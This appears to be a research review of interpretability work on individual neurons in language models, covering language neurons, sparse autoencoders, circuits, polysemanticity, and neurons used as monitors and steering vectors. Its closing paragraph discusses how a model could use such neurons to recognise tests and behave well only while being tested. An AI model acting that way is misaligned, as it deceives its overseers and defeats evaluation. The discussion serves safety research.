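The sets clearly matter more than random neurons do. But zeroing the Spanish set hurt French almost as much as zeroing the French set, so the name "French neurons" overstates how specific they are to French. Tang and colleagues also raised each neuron in a set to its average activation in the desired language. This increased the share of French questions that the model answered in French from 73% to 90%, and the share of Indonesian questions answered in Indonesian from 40% to 99%.

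Getting a model to write in a language is easier than making it more capable in that language. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on tasks in English and tested them in languages such as Hindi, Urdu and Vietnamese. Turning up the target language's neurons gave no consistent improvement. For example, setting these neurons to their average activation in Llama changed its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu and from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese.

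Mondal and colleagues also argue that zero is not a true "off" value in these models, because zeroing made text prediction worse without much reducing task scores, but their task results are mixed. On a Chinese question-answering test, zeroing the neurons chosen by entropy cut Llama's score from 56 to 33 and Mistral Nemo's from 47 to 14. The scores fell little only when the neurons were chosen by a different rule.

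*Language Arithmetics* (2025) also found that setting neurons to zero didn't produce the required effect, so it set them to −1 in Llama-3.1-8B and −2.5 in Mistral Nemo. Llama uses the SiLU activation function where Pythia uses GELU, and SiLU never outputs less than about −0.28. If the paper replaced SiLU's output with these values, it went well beyond switching the neurons off, and the damage may overstate what they normally do.

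How researchers choose the neurons matters at least as much as the value they set them to. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) compared selection by entropy with its own method, which traces each prediction backwards and credits the neurons that contributed to it. Le and Li zeroed sets of equal size in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Zeroing the entropy method's Vietnamese set moved accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test from 37% to 38%, while zeroing the CRANE set cut it to 22%, no better than guessing among four options. But zeroing the same CRANE set also cut accuracy on an English test from 46% to 35%, and zeroing CRANE's Chinese set harmed Chinese less than zeroing random neurons did. Contribution seems a better basis for choosing neurons than activity, though it doesn't reliably isolate one language.

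*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) shows the clearest separation between effects on the target language and effects on others. It selected 2,972 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, about 425 for each of seven languages, by comparing the whole range of each neuron's activations across languages, including negative values. Like Quirke and colleagues, it used mean ablation, setting each neuron to its average activation on other languages. The loss rose by an average of 1.198 in the target language and 0.006 in the others. Shifting random neurons from the same layers by an equivalent amount raised the loss by only 0.013, so the size of the shift doesn't explain the damage. Accuracy on a reading test fell by about 5 percentage points in the target language, from an average of 47%, and stayed about the same in the others.

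Chinese was an exception. Ablating the neurons specific to Chinese raised the loss by 0.01, but ablating 232 neurons that Chinese shares with Japanese raised it by 1.24. A search for only Chinese-specific neurons would have missed nearly all of the effect.

Results for programming languages are similar. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) used the entropy method to select about 400 neurons for 11 programming languages. Switching off one language's neurons mostly affected that language, but for some languages the method found no effective set.

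### One neuron or hundreds

In Pythia-70M, a single neuron accounts for a sizeable part of the model's skill in French or German. In models a hundred times larger, the big effects come from switching off hundreds or thousands of neurons together. Dividing the 1.198 rise in Llama-3.1-8B by 425 neurons gives about 0.003 each, but this is only a rough figure, because switching off redundant neurons together does more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

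Switching off a large set of neurons can break a model in ways that have little to do with language. When *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) switched off 1,000 neurons that help bring text into the model's internal representation, LLaMA3-8B produced gibberish in every language. Switching off 1,000 neurons that help turn this representation back into the output language sometimes had a more specific effect, such as a coherent answer in English to a question in Italian.

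*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found many language-specific neurons spread throughout a model, but none that controlled the output language alone. However, *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) reports one neuron that switched the output from English to Chinese on 12 of 12 prompts when pushed to a carefully chosen strength. Ablation instead tests whether the model needs a neuron to set the language. It may not, even if pushing that neuron can change the language, because other neurons may normally do the same work.

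## Whether single neurons are a good unit for understanding a model

Some neurons, such as the French neuron, seem to have one clear meaning, and switching one off changes the model's predictions roughly as that meaning would suggest. So perhaps a researcher could understand how a whole model works by writing down what each neuron means.

The premises hold up fairly well. Nobody has proved that a context neuron has only one meaning, but several appear to, and ablating one does harm mainly in its own context, though very little in Pythia-6.9B. But evidence about some neurons doesn't justify a conclusion about all of them. Gurnee and colleagues began with a list of features and searched for neurons to match. Such a search can show that readable neurons exist, but not how common they are, because it would give the same result whether or not the remaining neurons were readable. They tested 27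 context features. If each had its own neuron in Pythia-70M, those neurons would make up 27 of the model's 12,288, or 0.2%.

To estimate what share of neurons can be described, researchers have to choose neurons without regard to what they respond to, and then try to describe them. The results in 2023 were discouraging.

### The turn to sparse autoencoders

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They divided each neuron's range of activation, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled text from each. An annotator from the team then scored, blind, how well a single explanation fitted both the text and the neuron's effect on the output. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the annotator could not even guess what it represented.

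The same year, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model write an explanation of each neuron and then predict the neuron's activations from that explanation. Cammarata recalls that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by their most generous measure.

Bricken and colleagues proposed studying something other than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few patterns:

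$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the list of 512 activations on one token and $b$ is a fixed offset. Each $d_i$ is a direction, a fixed mixture of neurons, and $f_i$ is its strength on this token. Training penalises large values of $f_i$, so most are zero on any one token. The autoencoder the team examined most closely had 4,096 directions, eight for every neuron. The annotator also scored these learned directions, one activation interval at a time, and the median score was 12.

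Unlike the French neuron, the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues found doesn't correspond to any single neuron. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The neuron that follows the feature most closely fires on a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part. Bricken and colleagues attribute this mixing to the fact that languages almost never occur together, which would lead one to expect the same sharing in Pythia. Perhaps Pythia-70M has separate neurons for French and German because it has 24 times as many neurons as their model, or perhaps Arabic was too rare in their training data to get its own neuron. The two experiments can't separate these explanations.

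Sparse autoencoders also have drawbacks. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's version, the model lost 21% of the benefit that its MLP normally provides. The features also depend on how many directions the researcher allows. An autoencoder with 512 directions had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. One with 4,096 had three, and one with 16,384 had many more.

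### Circuits made of neurons

Even so, learned features became the usual choice for tracing how a model reaches an answer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that neurons had never been fairly compared with these features.

The paper's main test is subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated contribution to this preference, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average activations. The neurons they kept form a *circuit*, and its faithfulness is the share of the preference that survives:

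$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The number $m$ is the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs, measured with only the circuit intact ($C$), with the whole model intact ($M$), and with everything set to its average ($\varnothing$). About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

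Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, which is the sum of what its neurons add to the residual stream. The coordinates of that sum have no special meaning, for the same reason that the residual stream's don't. Switching to the activations just after the nonlinearity made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a less noisy estimate of contributions closed the remaining gap.

A small circuit implies that few neurons matter for one choice in one kind of sentence, not that each neuron has a single meaning. The same neurons could do many other things elsewhere. The paper's second experiment comes closer to testing what neurons mean. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas"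 group made the model name the capitals of other states. Rescaling just one "say a capital" neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. These results are impressive for the 23 neurons, but they don't explain the other 234. The paper concedes that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Neurons with two signs

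Pythia's neurons barely go below zero. Llama, Qwen and many other newer models use gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the residual stream $h$:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot h) \times (u \cdot h)$$

Here $g$ and $u$ are learned lists of weights, and SiLU is a function similar to GELU. If $g \cdot h$ is 3, SiLU gives 2.86 and the gate is open. The activation is then 5.7 if $u \cdot h$ is 2, and −5.7 if $u \cdot h$ is −2. If $g \cdot h$ is −3, SiLU gives −0.14, and the same two values of $u \cdot h$ produce activations of only −0.28 and 0.28.

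A gated neuron can fire strongly in either direction, adding its output weights $v$ to the residual stream on some tokens and subtracting them on others. Each sign is called a *pole*, and Cammarata counts the two separately. In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job and about 7% had two related jobs. Cammarata did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

The 90% figure is the share of poles with one main job, so it doesn't mean that 90% of neurons are monosemantic. A neuron that went positive on French and negative on tax law would have two clean poles but two meanings. If the poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have two clean poles, and many of those could still have two meanings. A pole with a main job can also have smaller ones. The model's *Titanic* neuron, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata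 warns that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing, and recommends treating it as a rough guide.

### Why neurons mix things

Cammarata also disputes that superposition explains polysemantic neurons. Part of the argument is based on InceptionV1, an image classifier in which almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata trained smaller versions, their neurons covered coarser categories, such as one neuron for all cars, rather than combining unrelated things.

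In Cammarata's explanation, a language model's neuron grows offshoots during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detects an arbitrary mixture of text.

This explains some mixtures better than others. "Prime factors" and "International Coven" activate the same early neuron in Pythia-70M, and it is hard to see how they could have a common origin, though nobody has followed that neuron through training. On the other hand, Cammarata found that no later neuron reads out the combination in the most famous example of superposition, a car feature that seemed to spread over several dog neurons in InceptionV1. The same may be true in Pythia. Gurnee and colleagues isolated "social security" by adding up three neurons themselves, which shows that the information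 is there, but not whether a later layer computes anything similar.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position, arguing that models use superposition to compress features in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. Linsefors reasons that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that using superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Linsefors also cites results from a method that splits a model's weights into working parts, in which the MLPs had fewer active parts than neurons.

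Even if Linsefors is right, each neuron need not respond to only one feature. Bricken and colleagues give a small example with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features, exactly one of which is present at a time. Each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only on feature A, the model can predict the next token with certainty when A is present, but otherwise has to split its probability evenly among three tokens, so its loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 = 0.82$. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and its loss is $\ln 2 = 0.69$. Training would therefore favor the neuron that fires on two features, even though there is no superposition.

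### What counts as one meaning

Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's meaning by its role. They trace which earlier neurons make it fire and which later ones use its output, and group its firings into *modes* with similar connections. Firings on two passages that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the model handles the passages the same way. Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic even by this standard.

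Shone and Dunlap instead look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" in two unrelated settings, when the answer is John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron mixes hacking with scripture if judged by the text that activates it, but its output promotes the same token in both settings. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John. Their figure of about 1% or less is for a neuron adding two unrelated concepts *at the same time*, so it doesn't rule out a neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and a different one when its activation is negative.

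Shone and Dunlap read the outputs with the J-lens, which estimates how a small change at one layer would affect the model's later predictions, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some of those positions add a lot of noise to the average, and offer a version of the J-lens that filters most of it out. Some of the readings behind the 1% figure may therefore be wrong, in either direction.

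These tests all differ from the one that neurons failed in 2023. In that test, Bricken and colleagues weighted weak and strong activations equally, because many neurons look monosemantic if one reads only their strongest examples. Tigges and colleagues concentrate on roughly the top and bottom 3% of activations. They justify this with an experiment on their model, which sends each token to only a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. For every token, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in the chosen experts, and the loss rose by only 2.9%.

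That is a good reason to care less about weak activations, but a small average increase in loss can hide a large increase on one kind of text. Switching off the French neuron in Pythia-70M raises the loss on French by 8%. If French made up 1% of the test text, the average loss would rise by only 0.08%, so an average increase of 2.9% could include dozens of effects of this size.

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether written descriptions of neurons were useful. A language model could use a description to tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task easier. In the harder task of simulating the neuron token by token, simulated activations in the strong range repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. An agent could also use the description to write text that activated the neuron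 more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult with a vague description.

The change since 2023 has several possible causes: the models are larger and have gated neurons, the tools are better, and the standard penalizes weak activations less. Applying the 2023 rubric to a current model would show how much the change in standard matters.

### More neurons in larger models

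The 2.9% result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each had to keep on each token to stay within the same rise in loss. In the four model families without mixture-of-experts layers, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose steeply.

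| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

inneratom-ai also found that the figure of 7.8% kept by Tigges and colleagues leaves out a shared expert that processes every token and that they did not touch. Counting its neurons raises the share to about 18%, or 12% if one ranks all the active neurons together.

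The number of neurons needed for an explanation depends on the question as well as the model. In one model, 200 neurons can explain subject–verb agreement, while a single token in Gemma 3 needs 286,000. The agreement experiment set every other neuron to its average over similar sentences, so those neurons still supplied whatever the sentences had in common. The 200 neurons therefore account only for the difference between a singular and a plural verb, whereas the 286,000 are needed to preserve the entire prediction. Even if every neuron has a perfectly clear meaning, reading them one at a time may be practical only for the narrower question.

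### The choice of text

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that Goodfire's conclusions depend on which documents it used. The worry is that neurons may be tidy on ordinary web text and much less so on gibberish, malicious prompts or patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. Those are the cases where people most need an explanation. The objection is a request for more tests, with no counterexample so far, but Pythia provides a reason to take it seriously. The neuron whose strongest activations were on German words beginning "Schönhe" looked quite different in a smaller sample of text.

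testingthewaters also suggests asking whether an explanation is more informative than simply reading the prompt. The French neuron usually fails this test, since anyone can see that a passage is in French. A neuron's meaning becomes more useful when it concerns something that isn't visible in the text, such as the unspoken step from Dallas to Texas.

### Functions that single neurons don't show

A more basic objection is that a model's parts may be real but made of mixtures of neurons rather than whole neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained small recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks. They compared two tasks that have nothing in common, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. If a network has a separate part for each task, removing one part should damage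 only its own task. They scored how well removing parts separated the tasks, with 0 meaning no separation, for parts made of whole neurons and for parts made of mixtures of neurons.

| Activation function | Whole neurons | Rotated mixtures | General linear mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The tanh network has separate parts, but studying it neuron by neuron would not reveal them. The softplus network is a better guide to transformer MLPs, because softplus has much the same shape as GELU, while tanh treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically. In the softplus network, individual neurons already separated the tasks fairly well, though mixtures of neurons did better.

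Saha and colleagues also separated grammar from meaning in language models, even though the same units were involved in both. They used a late layer's representation, averaged over all the tokens of a sentence. If that representation is the residual stream, there is little reason to expect its individual coordinates to be meaningful, so we can learn little about MLP neurons from this result.

### Detectors and steering

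A neuron can be useful even if we can't interpret the rest of the model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried using neurons as ready-made tools. They chose neurons using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions, and J-lens readings, so they needed no labeled examples or further training.

The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. To steer a model towards some behavior, a researcher adds a fixed list of numbers to its residual stream. A neuron's output weights are already such a list, and they worked about as well as lists found by training. In models that had been given extra training, comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the original model also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors.

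These results suit a shift in priorities at Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to focus on breaking models down completely into understandable parts and now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). For a monitor, whether a particular neuron fires on the right text matters more than whether 90% of the others are clean. A trained classifier is still the better choice where labeled examples exist.

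The model could use such neurons too. Gurnee and colleagues describe their neurons for kinds of document as a "minimal precursor for situational awareness", because a model could use them to detect whether its input came from the training data or from a test. A model that recognized tests might behave well only while someone was testing it. The neurons in the study are far from providing this ability. They distinguish patents from court opinions or emails, and Pythia saw all of these in training, so an active patent neuron does not indicate a test. Recognizing tests would require a neuron that responds to their distinctive features, such as the stock phrasing of exam questions, and Gurnee and colleagues did not search for one.
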